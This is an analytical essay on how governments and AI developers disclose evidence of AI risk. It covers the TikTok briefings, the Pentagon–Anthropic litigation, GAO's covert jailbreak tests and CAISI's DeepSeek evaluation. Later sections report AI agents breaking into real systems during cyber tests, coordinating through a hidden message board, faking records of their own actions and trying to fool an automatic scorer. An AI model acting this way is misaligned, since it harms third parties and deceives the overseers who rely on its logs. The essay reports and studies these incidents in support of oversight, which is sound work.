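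An outsider might conclude that the officials had shown the committee something alarming. How reasonable that is depends on how likely the members were to approve the bill anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the secret evidence is strong, and that the committee would approve the bill 95% of the time after hearing strong evidence. If the committee was already so hostile to TikTok that it would approve the bill 70% of the time on weak evidence, the vote raises the outsider's estimate only to 58%. If the committee was sceptical and would approve the bill only 20% of the time on weak evidence, the estimate rises to 83%. The unanimous vote of all 50 members adds little, since they had all listened to the same officials.

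The committee was probably closer to the hostile case. Many members had distrusted TikTok for years, and on the day of the vote the app urged its users to call Congress. The large number of calls annoyed members and gave them an example of the influence they feared, so the briefing was not the only reason for the result.

People who attended classified briefings that month also reached different conclusions. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing for the whole House that nothing she had heard was unique to TikTok. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Democrat and a Republican, were so troubled by what they heard that they asked the intelligence agencies to declassify it. Jacobs's objection resembles the argument about capability gain in the June dispute, since a danger common to every social network is a weak reason to single out one. But neither she nor the senators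 could describe the classified evidence to argue their case.

A classified briefing can work well for getting a decision, because it persuades some of the people who have the power to act and lets them press officials on weak points. Everyone else has to trust the people it persuaded. The public learns only what legislators choose to repeat, such as Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems.

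Officials could reduce this problem by answering narrow questions in public. For instance, House members asked whether other models could match Fable 5. A yes or no would have revealed nothing about Amazon's technique, and security researchers could have tested the answer themselves.

### A data plan that the government did not trust

TikTok had offered its own reassurance, a plan called Project Texas. Under the plan, the American company Oracle would store US users' data and inspect the app's source code, a separate US subsidiary would control access, and the government could shut the app down if TikTok broke the agreement. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan.

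This was more than a promise, because Oracle and the government would have had something to inspect. Officials still doubted that inspection would work. They said the source code ran to about two billion lines and would take Oracle three years to review. They also did not trust ByteDance to comply where the US government could not monitor it. TikTok complained that officials had stopped engaging with its draft agreement in 2022 without explaining what was wrong with it. If so, the company was trying to fix the plan without knowing what officials objected to.

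President Joe Biden signed the bill in April 2024, and TikTok challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. The Justice Department filed part of its case in secret, and TikTok received a version with long passages blacked out. In December the court upheld the law, relying only on the public filings. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland* (2025). The majority also said it had not used the classified evidence, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025) noted. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that in a separate opinion, writing, "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns."

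The judges did not need the secret file because the public case did not depend on proof of any particular act by TikTok. It was enough that the app collected data on about 170 million Americans and that Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand data over. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The judges also deferred heavily to officials' predictions about the danger. So the rulings do not confirm what members of Congress heard in March, and the public still cannot tell whether the classified evidence was strong.

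A court would have had more trouble doing this in a dispute like the one over the June export controls, because a judge can read a published Chinese statute but cannot assess what a jailbreak allows without seeing the tests.

Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law. In January 2026, a joint venture controlled mainly by non-Chinese investors then took over TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

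### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is an imperfect example of a government raising an alarm about a dangerous product, because it concerned limits on military use as well as safety. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic allowed the military to use its Claude models for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI surveillance could do.

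Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic and that the decision was final.

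The Pentagon gave its explanation afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote the memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its lines. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connected this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

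Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who said that a model does not change once the military has deployed it, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. If Anthropic trains a new version, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before they decide whether to install it. The government produced no evidence against any of this.

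### What happened once Anthropic saw the memo

Michael still told the court in a statement on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination behind one of the designations until 19 March. Michael's next statement, dated 24 March, omitted the claim about shutting Claude off. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

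This strongly supports the rule in Ralls. The main fear in the memo rested on a misunderstanding of the product, which Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up. The Pentagon could have shown the company the memo before acting, because nothing in it seems to have been secret. The government later filed the entire administrative record, the documents behind its decision, on the court's public docket. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon had granted after 18 months of vetting, so officials might have been able to discuss even classified concerns with some of its staff.

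Government lawyers later said that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. This is technically possible. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that they could train a model to misbehave when its input contained a hidden trigger, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The Pentagon's pre-deployment tests might miss such a trigger. But they might also miss one in any other developer's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than another company's "black box" model. It said the difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

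By then the two sides could inspect the same memo, emails and technical statements, but they still disagreed. None of this evidence could prove what Anthropic's leaders might do in future. Further tests would have helped only if they could reliably find hidden sabotage.

The officials' behaviour was some evidence of how frightened they were. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Two days after writing that the company was an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." It is odd to be close to a new contract with a company that you believe may sabotage your operations, even though a negotiator may keep talking to a supplier he distrusts, especially if the military already depends on it.

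### How much a court may review

The government argued that the court could not review some of its actions. It said that Hegseth's post on X was not a final decision, as judicial review requires, and several civilian agencies described dropping Claude as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin held that the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was final and reviewable, and government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. She also ruled against eight of the civilian agencies, but accepted that five others had not yet made final decisions.

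The government also asked Lin to be "most deferential" to the Pentagon's predictions about supply-chain risk. She replied that even maximum deference required some stated reason to suspect sabotage, and she found none. On 27 August she set the designation aside.

But Hegseth had used two different laws, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole jurisdiction over challenges under the second. In April that court refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth's judgement, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical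 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The third judge, Henderson, who had written the Ralls opinion, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

| Question | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did Hegseth use? | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
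| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, even with good motives |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes, because the government showed no urgency | No, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
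| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different laws explain part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Under the 2018 law, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, since the military can't use an old version forever. This reading makes the power very broad, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. The United States had also relied on what a supplier might do when it banned software from the Russian company Kaspersky, but in that case the worry was a foreign government.

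The judges' disagreement about urgency and motive does not depend on the wording of the statutes. Lin's argument on urgency was stronger. The Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have waited a week to hear from Anthropic. Lin also relied on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit about Hesai, a Chinese firm that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The court applied much the same rule as in Ralls, and held that the government must show a particular need for haste before it skips advance notice.

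The majority added that the lack of notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later received the supporting documents and responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. But Hegseth had called his decision final before the memo existed, and officials rarely reverse themselves after saying that. His rejection in June doesn't show that he would have rejected the same response in February.

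The evidence on motive is more mixed. Hegseth and Trump both attacked Anthropic's ideology when they announced the measures, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. But Hegseth had set a deadline for a specific contract term, and he acted when the deadline passed. Both motives may have influenced him, in which case the result depends on whether he would have imposed the designation without the public criticism.

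Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the later ruling left contractors less sure of what could get them labeled a supply-chain risk. Henderson argued in her dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

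On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse predicted at the time that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic is designated a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law but not under section 3252.

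## Government warnings published with their methods

Two US agencies have issued warnings about AI models and published accounts of the tests behind them, which the Pentagon did not do in its dispute with Anthropic. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were much easier to misuse than American ones. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had helped its staff plan terrorist attacks. Both agencies withheld some material, and critics have had more material to examine in one case than in the other.

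### Four covert tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and made public on 18 November, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that investigators ran in the spring without telling the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI tools for malicious purposes. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It tested the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

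*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They would end a test when a platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They first tried prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then used what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", and each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. All four plans named a location, and three suggested when to attack.

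The secrecy of the tests was a strength because it showed how the safeguards handled an attacker who looked like a paying customer. In joint testing, a developer knows who is attacking its model and can put its best people on the problem.

GAO withheld the prompts, the bypass techniques and the technical instructions in the plans. It also labelled the platforms A to D without identifying them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The first three omissions are clearly justified. The anonymity is more debatable, because customers might want to know which chatbot helped design a bomb. But each platform faced only one of the two scenarios, so if GAO had named them, readers would probably have ranked them in a way the tests could not support.

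### Who judged the plans

The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department and a director at an association of electric companies. They visited suggested sites, looked for the suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, but they built nothing. According to Brinsa, GAO said it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

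Brinsa cites a definition under which information was viable if somebody could probably carry out a plan based on it. That test is fairly narrow, since police, weather or incompetence could still defeat a plan that somebody is able to attempt. GAO concluded more broadly that malicious actors following the plans "could have caused grave harm" to the country. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who presented the results, said experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an impact. Those are informed opinions about written plans, and probably the best evidence GAO could get legally.

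The checks also found mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported that in one case the roads were in the wrong place, and in another high walls would have made the targets difficult to see. Anyone who visited the sites, as the investigators did, would have noticed both errors. They matter more as a sign that the platforms could get basic facts wrong while sounding confident, which would be more dangerous to a plotter in bomb instructions than in a map.

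### What one test per platform can show

GAO tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It bypassed the safeguards in all four attempts, which is still decent evidence that such bypasses were not rare. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time.

The evidence about any single platform is much weaker. GAO tested each one only once, and one test cannot distinguish a chatbot that nearly always produces a plan from one that does so a third of the time. The investigators were also professionals playing a role, and GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

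The tests show little about what would have happened to a real plotter. After the testing, one company suspended the covert account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. The companies presumably know, and could disclose the cause without helping an attacker. With a real plotter, they might also have called the police. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. None of these measures would take back a plan the user had already read, but the plan would be harder to carry out under police surveillance.

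### How much the chatbots added

GAO said the information was not new. The danger it saw was how fast the platforms assembled that information into viable plans, "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim about capability gain is the least supported in the report. Anthropic used the same measure to play down Amazon's finding in June.

GAO timed the chatbots but had no comparison group planning the same attacks without them. The estimate that planning without a chatbot takes weeks or months may be right, and an experienced bomb squad commander could make a sensible guess at it. But it may be far too high for a determined person with a search engine and access to a library.

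GAO could narrow this down with an experiment. It could give 20 people a chatbot and another 20 only a search engine, set them the same task, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. If the chatbot group finished in 10 hours on average and the search group in 200, Hassan would have a strong argument for legislation. If the search group averaged 15 hours, the companies could fairly say that their products had added little. GAO may have already considered the obvious problems with recruiting 40 people to plan bombings, but a safer task that needed similar skills would still give a better estimate than having none.

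Hassan, who takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027, did not dwell on any of these limits. She said a terrorist could come away with a "concrete playbook" and called the threat "no longer theoretical". She plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. GAO has fewer reasons to exaggerate than an agency that has already acted and needs to justify itself, so its warning deserves more weight. It can't order a model offline, it had no contract dispute with any of the four companies, and it works for both parties in Congress.

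### The companies' replies

Publishing the method let the developers respond to it directly, and their replies are more specific than anything either side said publicly on the first night of the June dispute.

Anthropic wrote that it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system. It said it could not verify GAO's findings and objected to the comparison between the models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". All four said their products had improved since the spring.

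By Brinsa's account, OpenAI also said that it reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. OpenAI was grading individual answers, while GAO was grading what its investigators had at the end. Both assessments can be correct, but GAO's is the one that matters to the public, because three bad answers may be all a person needs.

Walsh described a similar exchange with a company he did not name. Its representatives told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third received benign answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said, and added that GAO had got the information it wanted.

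These exchanges suggest that GAO and at least one developer had a shared record of the conversations. Anthropic's complaint suggests that it did not have one. ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, which seems somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic being unable to verify them. Perhaps Anthropic received GAO's conclusions without the transcripts, or could not find the covert accounts in its own logs. GAO could remove the doubt by giving each developer the full transcript of its own test.

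The claim that the products have improved is also easy to test, but nobody seems to have published such a test. GAO still has its prompts and could run them against the current models, publishing only the number of platforms that failed. As of December 2026, readers have published evidence that four chatbots failed in the spring, but only their makers' assurances that they have improved since.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

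CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025. Unlike GAO, CAISI could run the models on its own servers and name them without asking anybody, because DeepSeek releases their weights for anyone to download. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

| What CAISI measured | Result |
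|---|---|
| Answers to plainly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | 94% for R1-0528, against 8% for the US models |
| Agents obeying malicious instructions planted in their material | 12 times as likely with R1-0528 as with the US models |
| Repeating false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as often as the US models |
| Software engineering and cybersecurity tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
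| Cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |

The jailbreak result is the most striking, and the easiest to interpret because it includes both rates. A ratio alone can mislead. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 60% compared with 5%, which would rule a model out for most work, or 1.2% compared with 0.1%, which might not.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much wider conclusion, that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He had an interest in that conclusion because his department promotes American technology abroad. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 had also told CAISI to study whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line. CAISI's testers may have been scrupulous, but their employer wanted a particular answer before they started, so the findings that outsiders can't check deserve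 less weight.

### Which models to compare

The objection is strongest over the choice of American models, because others would have looked much worse than the ones CAISI chose. In January 2025, researchers at the American network equipment maker Cisco used an automated jailbreak to try 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none. Among the American models, Meta's Llama 3.1, which is open, failed to block 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86%. CAISI's selection was reasonable in one respect, since it included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, and not only models protected by a company's own filters.

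This independent test used an earlier DeepSeek model, so it does not replicate CAISI's work, but it supports the same conclusion about DeepSeek. It also weakens Lutnick's conclusion, because the gap might have almost disappeared if CAISI had used Llama 3.1 as its American example. Similarly, the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking was Grok 4.5, which is American. How hard a model is to jailbreak seems to depend more on how much its developer has spent on safeguards than on the developer's nationality.

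DeepSeek does not appear to have answered CAISI publicly. About two weeks earlier, in a *Nature* paper on R1, it had rated the model's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. Cisco's figures suggest that GPT-4o was a low standard. DeepSeek also said that R1 was safer when combined with its separate risk controls. CAISI tested the bare models, so its results apply best to a business that downloads one and runs it without adding protections, and less to people who use DeepSeek's app.

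CAISI's figures are more than a year old, and it has since evaluated newer Chinese models, so the 94% may not describe what DeepSeek offers today.

### What outsiders can repeat

CAISI used public benchmarks as well as private ones built with universities and other federal agencies. Anyone with enough computing power can run the public benchmarks on the same DeepSeek models and compare the scores, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on the private ones. A sceptic in Beijing could also write new malicious requests, apply a known jailbreak, and check whether R1-0528 still answers nearly all of them. If it refused most, that would cast doubt on CAISI's finding.

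Repeating the tests would not settle every argument, because some of the findings depend on judgment. Somebody has to decide which statements about Taiwan or Xinjiang count as misleading narratives, and a Chinese laboratory would judge the same transcripts differently. A buyer who only wants help with spreadsheets may not care about those narratives. The cost comparison depends on whether the buyer pays a hosting company or already owns the machines. In GAO's case, somebody has to decide whether a plan with misplaced roads is viable and how much saving a few weeks matters to a terrorist. Published methods let people see and dispute these choices, but more testing will not show which is right.

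R1-0528's downloaded weights do not change, so a laboratory can check CAISI's claim about that model in 2030 as well as it could in 2025. GAO tested hosted products that their makers alter and retire, and it did not publish the versions, so outsiders may already be unable to check its results. But hosted models have an advantage for public safety, because OpenAI or Anthropic can repair one for every user at once, while DeepSeek cannot recall the copies of R1-0528 that people have already downloaded.

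## Incidents recorded only by the developer

GAO and CAISI could publish their methods because they had run the tests themselves. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's test systems, the developer's logs may be the only evidence, and a regulator has to ask for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each learned that models being tested for hacking ability had broken into real computer systems. UK AISI had a similar case in its own laboratory.

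In a typical test of this kind, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do. OpenAI's models got onto the internet by exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's and Meta's had access because of configuration errors, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and UK AISI allowed access on purpose.

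| Case | Who noticed | Time from discovery to disclosure | What came out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's security monitoring, three days after the victim had announced a break-in | Two days | A technical report in August | Three researchers, six days on site |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's news | Six days | Two reports and one transcript | Review by METR agreed |
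| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | Some weeks | A summary in September | Part of the same review |
| UK AISI | Its own security team | Seven days | An incident report, then a study of causes | Anthropic's separate analysis; METR review planned |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | A short statement | None known |
| Google | Not public; Google learned in late July | About seven weeks | Confirmation of a newspaper story | None known |

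### Anthropic changes its reading

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found the three incidents a day later. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched, or had not disclosed what it found, the organisations might never have known.

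Anthropic published its account within a week but got some important things wrong. The AI agents it used to search the runs missed a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. Staff found a fourth break-in, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts for a planned outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins of similar severity.

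The July account also described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mainly at fault. Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems it attacked were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that it believed this. By September, the company had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts and varied the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 changed its behaviour little when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed the model's biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own words.

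In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When staff reran the episode, the model kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

These corrections all made the incidents look worse than Anthropic had first reported. The company deserves credit for publishing them, and I see no reason to think the July account was deliberately slanted. But a regulator who had only that account would have worried mostly about network settings.

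METR's review could also test the September account. Its agreement with Anthropic covers eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident was much larger. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

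OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, two days after a security alert. The delay is longer if counted from late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet then. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this activity meant. They had the affected system rebuilt. Tests then resumed, and the agents soon rebuilt their message board.

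OpenAI invited outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

The researchers first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board (METR, 2026). The larger set led them to revise their report substantially.

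The researchers also checked for missing files by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. This is a good test because a company that withheld transcripts would leave messages with no matching transcript. If the researchers had found a transcript for all 100, for example, they could have been about 95% confident that less than 3% of messages lacked one. They concluded that their set of transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

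The review still had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period under review, which excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The researchers were allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and they said that none affected their conclusions except those they noted.

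The researchers also could not question the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the transcripts, and warned that they could not rule out deception in its analysis because it had taken part in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, though all the examples the researchers found were small tests.

The outsiders' interpretation differs from OpenAI's on at least one point. OpenAI described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

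### Silence at Google, a few words from Meta

In May, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers during a test by Irregular, a security firm, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Google learned of this in late July but did not think it required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The incidents became public through The Wall Street Journal, and Google then confirmed them in September.

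For those seven weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google was hiding bad news or had none, as in Dye's model of disclosure.

Irregular had also run the tests behind Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic told the firm about them on 27 July, and Google heard about its own a few days later, so Irregular may have checked its work for other clients. Nobody had a duty to warn the whole industry that Irregular's test environments might be open to the internet.

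Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August in a statement that did not name the company its model had hacked. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the statement brief and vague. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta would issue a full retrospective after its investigation. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter in August calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

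### When the government had the logs

In the British case, the government had run the test and the developer had to ask what its model had done, which reversed their usual positions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions UK AISI counted.

UK AISI disclosed its own mistakes, which were that it had left internet access open without monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time, and that some of its instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe the task was impossible within the rules. But like the companies, it was investigating itself. METR was to review this case as well.

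On 23 October, UK AISI (2026) published a study of why the model had behaved this way, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. The public is better off with this disagreement than with either report alone, because if the models could tell, the improvement may disappear outside tests.

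### What regulators can demand

All these disclosures were voluntary, at least in the form the public saw. Four legal routes could produce a fuller account.

| Route | What the authority gets | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, information request | Technical documents and any other information needed to judge compliance | National authorities, subject to rules protecting trade secrets |
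| EU AI Act, model evaluation | Access to the model, including source code if needed | Independent experts the Commission appoints |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Congress and other law enforcers, under confidentiality rules; the public mainly if a case follows |
| California's SB 53 | A report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident" | The governor, legislators and other agencies; the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |

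The European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October, its AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that it asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

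The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A reassurance given under that threat deserves more weight than the same reassurance posted on a website. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, which the US government did not do before its June order.

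It is less clear that the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The exemption fits OpenAI's main model well, since the company never meant to release it. It also fits Anthropic's four incidents, which happened in the company's pre-release tests.

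The Commission could reply that about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to address risks that arise from the models' development, and to protect their infrastructure. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", though that phrase does not clearly describe a test that reached the real world by accident. The argument from GPT-5.6 Sol seems the strongest to me, but it would give the Commission its clearest authority over the model that mattered least in the attack.

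The Commission was still assessing the companies' answers on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

The FTC has no special law on AI incidents, so it is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This approach is suited to checking whether what a company told its customers matched its logs. It is a poor way to spread technical lessons, because the agency normally keeps what it collects confidential, and a company that expects a lawsuit will have lawyers check every sentence.

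SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, seems closest to what is needed, but it defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The faked transcripts at OpenAI might qualify, but Anthropic's four incidents probably would not, since the company found no attempt at concealment. The state keeps individual reports out of public records, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone filed one.

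A deadline that starts at discovery also never starts for a company that avoids looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have four break-ins recorded in their logs. One searches for a month, finds and reports all four, and then faces questions from regulators and lawsuits from victims. The other never searches and has nothing to report. Legislators could require developers to search, but they would have to specify how, and even a search made in good faith can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first one did.

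### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation regulators have faced a version of this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

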